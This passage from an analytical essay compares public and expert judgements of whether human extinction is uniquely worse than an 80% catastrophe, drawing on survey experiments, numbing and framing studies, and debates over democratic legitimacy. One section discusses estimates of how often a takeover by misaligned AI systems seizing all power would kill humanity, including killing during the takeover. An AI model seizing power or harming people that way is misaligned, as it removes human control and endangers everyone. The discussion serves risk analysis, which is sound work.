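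However, people who care only about existing people do not all reach this conclusion. A participant in the 2025 debate saw no value in creating future beings for their own sake, and so thought that preventing extinction would benefit at most the billions who would otherwise die. But if humanity survives, astronomical numbers of beings will exist, and their lives can go well or badly. The participant therefore gave priority to improving the futures in which people survive. Someone who reasons this way could easily judge a miserable disempowerment worse than extinction.

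That conclusion requires counting the suffering of people who do not yet exist but not the loss of their happiness. Greenblatt thinks that caring only about existing people, and so ignoring both, is very implausible, because then the torture of any number of new people would not matter.

### When the difference changes a decision

How much this matters in practice depends partly on how often AI takeovers would kill everyone. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt guesses that about a quarter of takeovers would lead to human extinction within 300 years, and that on average about half the people alive at the time would die. A takeover here means that misaligned AI systems seize effectively all power.

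The estimate assumes that an AI system with no interest in humans would probably kill them as a by-product of industrial expansion, for instance by boiling the oceans. But sparing them would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and take less than a billionth of the resources the system could eventually reach. A slight preference for keeping people alive might therefore be enough for the system to spare them.

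Greenblatt gives an 85% chance that the machines would have such a preference, either of their own or because other civilisations might reward them for it. He gives a 20% chance that it would not be enough, perhaps because rival machines were racing each other, which leaves roughly a 70% chance that a slight preference exists and is enough (0.85 × 0.8). After allowing for machines that care more than slightly or have no wish to expand fast, he puts the chance of extinction through industrial expansion at 15%. He adds about 4% for machines that actively want to kill people and 5% for killing during the takeover to make it easier or safer.

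Greenblatt says these are guesses, and the total depends heavily on the first one. One commenter on the notes put the chance that the machines would care even a little at 10% to 15% at most. Using that figure instead of 85% lowers the chance that a slight preference saves humanity from about 70% to about 10%, which makes extinction the likely result of a takeover. Other estimates vary widely. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* thought the chance of billions of deaths in a takeover was nearer 50% than 99%, while another forecaster's figures implied that 89% of people would die on average. MacAskill thinks the chance that the species survives a takeover until at least 2100 may be 80% or more.

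Greenblatt says moderate disagreements about these numbers should rarely change what anyone does. This is true of most AI safety work, because preventing a takeover prevents both the deaths and the loss of control. The difference matters when someone must choose between preventing takeovers and making them less deadly, for example by training AI systems to value human survival even if their other goals go wrong.

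Suppose the chance of a takeover is 10% and Greenblatt's other figures are right. One project would cut that chance to 9%. Another would leave it at 10% but cut the chance that a takeover causes extinction from 25% to 15%. The table assumes eight billion people, of whom 35% die in takeovers that humanity survives, as in the notes. It also assumes that a takeover destroys 80% of the future's value whether or not humans survive.

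| Benefit | Fewer takeovers | Less deadly takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths prevented among people now alive | 41 million | 52 million |
| Fall in the chance of extinction, in percentage points | 0.25 | 1 |
| Share of the future's value saved | 0.8% | none |

Someone who counts present deaths should slightly prefer the second project. Someone who, like Frick, values humanity's survival for its own sake has a much stronger reason to prefer it, since it does four times as much to prevent extinction. On Greenblatt's argument, the first project is so much better that the second matters little by comparison. Asking AI researchers to make this choice in a survey would reveal far more about how they compare the two outcomes than asking them for another joint probability.

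People divide in a similar way over whether to delay advanced AI. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the world's population. Suppose well-behaved advanced AI would soon prevent all those deaths, so that each year of delay means 60 million more deaths. For someone who counts only the deaths of existing people, a year's delay is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a takeover by more than 0.75 percentage points, assuming takeovers kill everyone. If takeovers kill half of humanity on average, the delay has to lower the chance by more than 1.5 points.

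Greenblatt's rough estimate for people who care about those now alive is 1 point per year, between these two figures. For committed longtermists he suggests 0.01 to 0.1 points, a threshold that hardly depends on how many people a takeover would kill. Evidence that machines would probably spare humanity should therefore make the first group much more willing to go ahead, but barely affect the longtermists' willingness.

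## Why public and expert judgements differ

Most people who work on existential risk judge the second difference, between near-extinction and extinction, to be the greater one, while most of the public choose the first. There are at least five possible reasons. The public may overlook the long run, feel too little as the number of deaths grows, expect a worse future than experts do, or hold different values. The gap may also arise because few people take up the subject unless they already find extinction uniquely bad. More than one of these explanations can be true, but they don't all predict the same results.

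### Overlooking the long run

If people leave the future out of their answers because they haven't thought of it, mentioning it should change those answers, as the reminder in the 2019 experiments did. Participants were randomly assigned to versions with or without the reminder, so comparing the groups gives a rough estimate of how much this neglect explains. The reminder, a few sentences long, would change the answers of about a third of the British participants who otherwise choose the first difference, and about a quarter of the Americans. Something else must explain the remaining answers, unless those participants skimmed the reminder.

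In a post about the experiments, Schubert and colleagues suggest that answers about extinction might shift more easily than most because the questions are intrinsically hard, few people have thought much about them, and the distant future feels remote, which may put people in a different frame of mind. If unfamiliarity is the cause, answers should settle once people have spent time on the subject. Nobody seems to have followed the same participants long enough to test this.

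### Feelings that lag behind the numbers

Perhaps people do consider everyone at stake but can't feel the difference between billions and trillions. In *If I Look at the Mass I Will Never Act*, the psychologist Paul Slovic argues that people who would go to great lengths to rescue one victim often become "numbly indifferent" to victims who are "one of many". He calls this psychic numbing and uses it to help explain why good people have repeatedly ignored genocide.

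Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2014), in *Compassion Fade*, found signs of something similar with only two victims. They asked 208 Swedish students how much they would give, up to 70 kronor, to help children facing starvation. Some students saw a photograph and description of a girl, some saw a boy, and some saw both and were told that the money would go to both. The average offer was 37.7 kronor for one child and 26.3 for two. Another 168 students could give real money from 70 kronor they had just earned. They gave an average of 24.5 kronor for one child and 21.5 for two, a difference that is significant only on a one-sided test. Students also felt better about giving to one child, and this statistically accounted for the larger gifts. However, *The elusive power of the individual victim* reports finding no difference between appeals for one victim and appeals for many.

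*Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, 1996) cites a study in which the perceived size of a war grew with the number of deaths raised to the power 0.32. A war that killed nine times as many people would therefore seem only about twice as large. When participants read the same totals as deaths per day, the exponent rose to 0.99, so perceived size grew almost in proportion to deaths.

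In one experiment, Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues told 54 students about two programmes that would each save 4,500 refugees from cholera, one in a camp of 11,000 people and the other in a camp of 250,000. About 44% thought it better to save lives in the smaller camp, and 14% preferred the larger. *Numbing or sensitization?* (Ziano, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) repeated this work with 4,799 participants in all. Three repeats of the cholera experiment found the opposite preference. Two repeats of a companion experiment, in which participants rated the benefit of sending a water-purification plane to camps of different sizes, found numbing. Numbing seems to be real in some settings, but it depends a good deal on how researchers ask.

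People who think only about deaths would choose the first difference even without numbing of this kind, though numbing would make it look larger to them. In an 80% catastrophe, the first difference is four times the second if badness is proportional to the death toll, and would be about 13 times the second if badness grew with the toll raised to the power 0.32. Numbing could therefore explain why the public and longtermists disagree only if it changed the answers of people who also count future lives.

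Suppose a person counts a missing future life as a loss equal to a death and expects the survivors of an 80% catastrophe to recover. Suppose also that how bad an outcome feels to them equals the total number of lives lost raised to some power. The table shows how many future lives there must be for this person to find extinction uniquely bad, and how large the second difference seems to them if the future holds Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives.

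| Exponent | Future lives needed | Second difference as a multiple of the first, with 10¹⁶ future lives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no numbing) | 4.8 billion | 1.6 million |
| 0.5 | 17.6 billion | about 1,250 |
| 0.32 (the war study) | about 48 billion | about 95 |
| 0.1 | about 6.5 trillion | about 3 |

Numbing greatly shrinks the ratio, which could explain why people who agree with Parfit's ranking of the differences would still balk at a factor of a million. But it doesn't reverse the ranking, even at an exponent of 0.1. For the ranking to reverse, people must also give the future little weight for some other reason, such as forgetting about it, expecting it to be short, or doubting that the unborn count. Numbing also doesn't explain why a reminder that leaves the death tolls unchanged would change anyone's judgement.

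### Expecting a worse future

People who expect a miserable future have little reason to regret losing it, so optimists should judge extinction to be worse than pessimists do. In their 2019 survey, Schubert and colleagues found that people who expected a better future did judge extinction to be worse, as did people who called themselves optimistic in general (a correlation of 0.32). But the average participant expected a future much like the present, so pessimism is a poor explanation of why most people choose the first difference.

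The gap between existential risk mitigators and the public was much smaller when both groups read a description of a utopian future. On the plain question, the share of mitigators who chose the second difference was 62 percentage points higher than the British share. Among those who read the description, it was 18 points higher. The gap with Americans fell from 67 points to 28. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to be about what the future holds, or whether to think about it at all, since the description specified a good future and prompted respondents to consider it. The mitigators' answers hardly changed, presumably because many of them already had a good future in mind, though at 86% their share also had little room to rise.

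### Different values

If the two groups value different things, some gap should remain once they agree on the facts, and those 18 and 28 points are a rough measure of it. Other findings are also consistent with a difference in values. People value additional happy lives less as populations grow, and care less about more distant generations. Coleman and colleagues taught Americans to weigh small risks of huge losses, but this did not change how much priority they gave to preventing extinction, as would be expected if the obstacle were not a lack of skill.

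A difference in values is hard to distinguish from an oversight. When a question about extinction doesn't mention future people, someone who thinks that people who never come to exist can't lose anything will give the same answer as someone who forgot about them. A reminder should change the second person's answer but not the first's. The best place to look for a real difference in values is therefore among people whose answers don't change after a reminder, though this group will also include anyone who wasn't paying attention.

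The values behind the longtermist sum are also unusual among philosophers. *Democratising Risk* (Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, 2021) cites a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories on which the rightness of an act depends on its outcomes. Total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's well-being as Bostrom's sum does, is one theory in that family, so it must have fewer supporters. Comparing the public with people who work on existential risk therefore does not show how the public differs from moral philosophers.

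### Who becomes an expert

The mitigators named reducing existential risk as their most important cause, and few people would do that unless they thought extinction was exceptionally bad. They could therefore have given much the same answer even if none of them had learned anything from working on the subject.

Selection alone would produce the gap if people who find extinction uniquely bad were about 20 times as likely as other people to become mitigators. On the plain question, 50 British participants chose the second difference and 163 the first, odds of about 0.3 to 1. Among the mitigators, 24 chose the second and 4 the first, odds of 6 to 1. If the mitigators were instead drawn from people like the Oxford students, whose odds were 24 to 41, the factor would be only about ten. Both factors are quite believable for a cause that most people have little other reason to put first.

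If selection explains the difference, experts chosen for their knowledge should answer more like the public than experts chosen for their commitment do. Nobody seems to have tested this by putting Parfit's question to epidemiologists, nuclear strategists or a broad sample of AI researchers. The summit of existential risk leaders can't substitute for these groups, because it has the same selection problem.

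Selection does not explain how mitigators came to hold their view. Some may have had the intuition since childhood, and others may have read Parfit as students and found him convincing. Even a sound argument will make the field look one-sided if it persuades one reader in twenty and those are the readers who go to work on the problem.

### Should the public's answers count for less?

Some writers use the instability of the public's answers as a reason to set them aside. Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

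1. Many people change their answer when a reminder draws attention to the long-term consequences.
2. The reminder only draws attention to something they could have worked out, so their original answer rested on neglect.
3. A judgement that rests on neglecting something relevant is weak evidence about the question.
4. The public's unprompted answers are therefore weak evidence about whether extinction is uniquely bad.

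Schubert and colleagues cautiously argue that the unprompted answers "should not necessarily be seen as reflecting people's well-considered views". Warren more firmly blames cognitive biases.

The opening step doesn't account for many of the participants. After the reminder, about half of the British participants and three fifths of the Americans still chose the first difference, contrary to Parfit's view. If they had originally neglected the long term, a direct request to consider it didn't correct that. A defender of the argument could say that the answers given after the reminder are the considered ones and should count, but even those answers give longtermists little support.

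The next step assumes that the reminder only directed attention. But it may also have influenced people's answers by hinting at the one the researchers hoped for. And because it mentioned recovery, some of those who switched may have already been considering the future and simply corrected a belief about the survivors.

The claim that people neglect a relevant consideration when they leave out the lives that extinction would prevent assumes that those missing lives matter, which is a large part of what Parfit's critics deny. On Finneron-Burns's contractualist view, people who will never exist have no complaint against anyone, so leaving them out of a decision isn't careless. The argument works better against people who would admit, when reminded, that they had forgotten something important. The 2019 experiments didn't ask participants whether they felt that way.

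Even if every step of the argument held, it would only remove evidence for the public's answer, without supporting the opposite one. A longtermist who accepts the argument still has to show that extinction is uniquely bad, and that depends on the premises about the size, quality and value of the future.

### The same doubts about experts

A critic can also argue that selection and shared reading skew the experts' judgements. Cremer and Kemp trace the field's most popular definitions of existential risk to Bostrom, whose 2002 and 2013 papers together had 1,046 citations by May 2021. One of the few papers that proposed a different approach had 24 citations. Most of the field works in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area. If the 24 mitigators who chose the second difference learned the argument for it from the same few texts and discussed it with the same colleagues, their agreement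 is much weaker evidence than 24 opinions formed separately.

Experts' judgements may also be as sensitive to wording as anyone else's. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 academics from other fields. In one scenario, a disease was expected to kill 800 people. One programme would certainly save 200 of them. The other had a one in four chance of saving all 800 and would otherwise save nobody. Some participants were told how many people would be saved under each option, and others were told how many would die. The table combines their answers with those to a similar scenario about a nuclear accident.

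| Chose the gamble | Worded as people saved | Worded as people who die |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 32% | 79% |
| Other academics | 43% | 83% |

The order of the questions mattered too. Participants judged two ways of saving five people from a runaway boxcar: flipping a switch that diverts it towards one person, or pushing someone into its path. When the switch came first, 24% rated the two acts as morally equal, and when it came second, 45% did. Philosophy professors who specialised in ethics shifted at least as much as other philosophers. Some of them saw a version in which the person falls through a trapdoor. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also made half the participants wait 15 seconds and asked them to think about other ways of describing each case, but this didn't reduce the effects. Nor were the effects smaller among participants who knew the problems, reported expertise, or already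 held a stable opinion.

The same paper cites research in which philosophers scored higher than other people on the Cognitive Reflection Test, but their moral judgements were no less affected by how a question was worded. This is a problem for anyone who relies on the link between high scores and choosing the second difference, because the ability to resist a tempting wrong answer in arithmetic evidently doesn't protect people from the effects of wording.

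One of the experts' replies is that the two wordings may convey different information. The psychologist David Mandel has suggested that people may read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200" and "400 will die" as "at least 400", in which case it is reasonable to prefer the safe option under the first wording and the gamble under the second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman answer that the effect should then have been just as strong in the second scenario each person saw, but it was weaker. Experts who know that the numbers are meant to be exact should also have been less affected, and they weren't.

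A later experiment had somewhat more favourable results for philosophers. Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, gave moral philosophers and lay people five scenarios, each with a different kind of framing. In one, a man can save five swimmers from a shark by diverting it towards a fisherman, and the question mentions either saving the swimmers or killing the fisherman. That wording significantly affected lay people but not philosophers, though the result would not have been significant if the researchers had corrected for running several tests. Framing did affect the philosophers in a scenario like the disease case. Across all five scenarios, it affected them less than lay people, but the difference was not reliable. Horvath and Wiegmann describe the issue as "anything but settled", which seems fair.

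Schwitzgebel and Cushman were surprised by their result. They are still inclined to think that the order of two questions wouldn't change the minds of the leading writers on a problem, but they haven't found evidence of a level of expertise at which the effect disappears.

Perhaps the best reply is that longtermists don't ask anyone to rely on intuition. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's participants typically took between half a minute and two minutes over a puzzle, while the argument about the size of the future is written down, so critics can check each step. This is true of the arithmetic but less so of the premise that adding happy people makes the world better, which philosophers defend and attack largely by appealing to judgements about imagined cases, such as the child whose life would be nothing but agony. Neither Schwitzgebel and Cushman nor Schubert and colleagues, who gave the mitigators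 only two versions of the question, tested how far such judgements shift with wording. It would be cheap to test both groups with the catastrophe described as one that a fifth of humanity survives, instead of one that kills 80%.

### Whose judgement should guide policy

Cremer and Kemp, who worked at existential risk research centres in Oxford and Cambridge when they wrote, object to how much their field is influenced by what they call the techno-utopian approach. They describe it as a mixture of total utilitarianism, longtermism and transhumanism, the view that there is value in humans developing into something beyond their present form. They think few people hold this combination of beliefs, and that relying on it alone is dangerous given how uncertain everyone should be about ethics. They say that experts who dismiss the public's moral intuitions "must have strong arguments to do so".

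The disagreement matters for policy because it changes which sacrifices look acceptable. Cremer and Kemp think it very unlikely that a diverse group of citizens would agree to sacrifice a billion living people for a tiny improvement in humanity's chance of reaching an intergalactic future. The 2019 results roughly support this view. Someone might judge the difference between no catastrophe and one that kills 80% of people to be greater than the difference between that catastrophe and extinction. If they count every death equally and expect the survivors to recover, they value the lost future at no more than 4.8 billion deaths, given a population of 8 billion. Extinction is then at most as bad as 12.8 billion deaths, and cutting its probability by one percentage point is worth at most 128 million lives. For someone who counts Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives in full, the same cut is worth 100 trillion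 lives, far more than the number of people alive.

Cremer and Kemp want ordinary citizens to deliberate in assemblies and approve policies on risks before governments adopt them, partly because they think diverse groups make better decisions and partly as a safeguard against extreme measures such as worldwide surveillance. They also want researchers to study how likely extinction is separately from how bad it would be. They expect broad agreement that extinction should not happen, but serious conflict over other outcomes that researchers also call existential, such as a sustainable and fair society that lasts for a billion years without much new technology.

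AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion*, a guest commentary from September 2026, makes a similar complaint about the staff of AI companies. It contends that a large fraction of people involved in AI development lean towards total utilitarianism, and that letting a view most of the public rejects shape the technology would be "profoundly undemocratic". Its evidence is thin, consisting of personal and professional ties between senior staff and effective altruism, and estimates by one researcher, Andrew Critch of the University of California, Berkeley. Critch thinks about 5% of AI professionals accept human extinction because AI will be fitter to survive, and about 10% because AI will be morally superior. The commentary concedes that perhaps none of the people it names would endorse extinction, but warns that some would risk human survival for the chance to create an immense number of blissful machines.

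This seems to contradict Schubert and colleagues' finding that mitigators were the people most likely to call extinction uniquely bad, but the same values can lead to both views. A person who finds extinction terrible because it prevents 10¹⁶ happy lives may mind it much less if machines will live those lives instead. According to AI Frontiers, Bostrom's former institute in Oxford sometimes used separate terms for risks to intelligent life from Earth and risks to humans in particular. Someone who cares about the victims, or about humanity itself, would find no comfort in the machines. So people who seem less troubled by extinction when they answer Parfit's question might be more strongly opposed to being replaced by machines. Researchers could test this by adding happy machine successors to the third outcome in Parfit's question.

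Longtermists respond to complaints about representativeness by arguing that a moral view's popularity doesn't settle whether it is right. Parfit expected most people to reject his view on extinction, and large majorities have accepted slavery. Cremer and Kemp agree that representativeness "says nothing" about whether a view is right or wrong.

The case for deciding democratically holds even if longtermists are right, because being right doesn't entitle them to decide. A surgeon may be correct that a patient needs an operation and still need the patient's consent. Longtermists can reply that most of the people affected haven't been born, and that an assembly of living citizens gives them no vote. This is a real gap in the democratic proposal, but it doesn't give a small group of researchers the right to vote on behalf of future people, particularly when philosophers disagree about whether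 people who might never exist have interests to represent.

Deliberation would also produce better evidence. If randomly chosen citizens spent a weekend hearing Parfit's argument and the case against it from people who held each view, their answers would be much harder to attribute to neglect or a researcher's hint. They might well move towards the experts' view. If they didn't, longtermists would find it difficult to keep saying that the public had simply not thought about the question.
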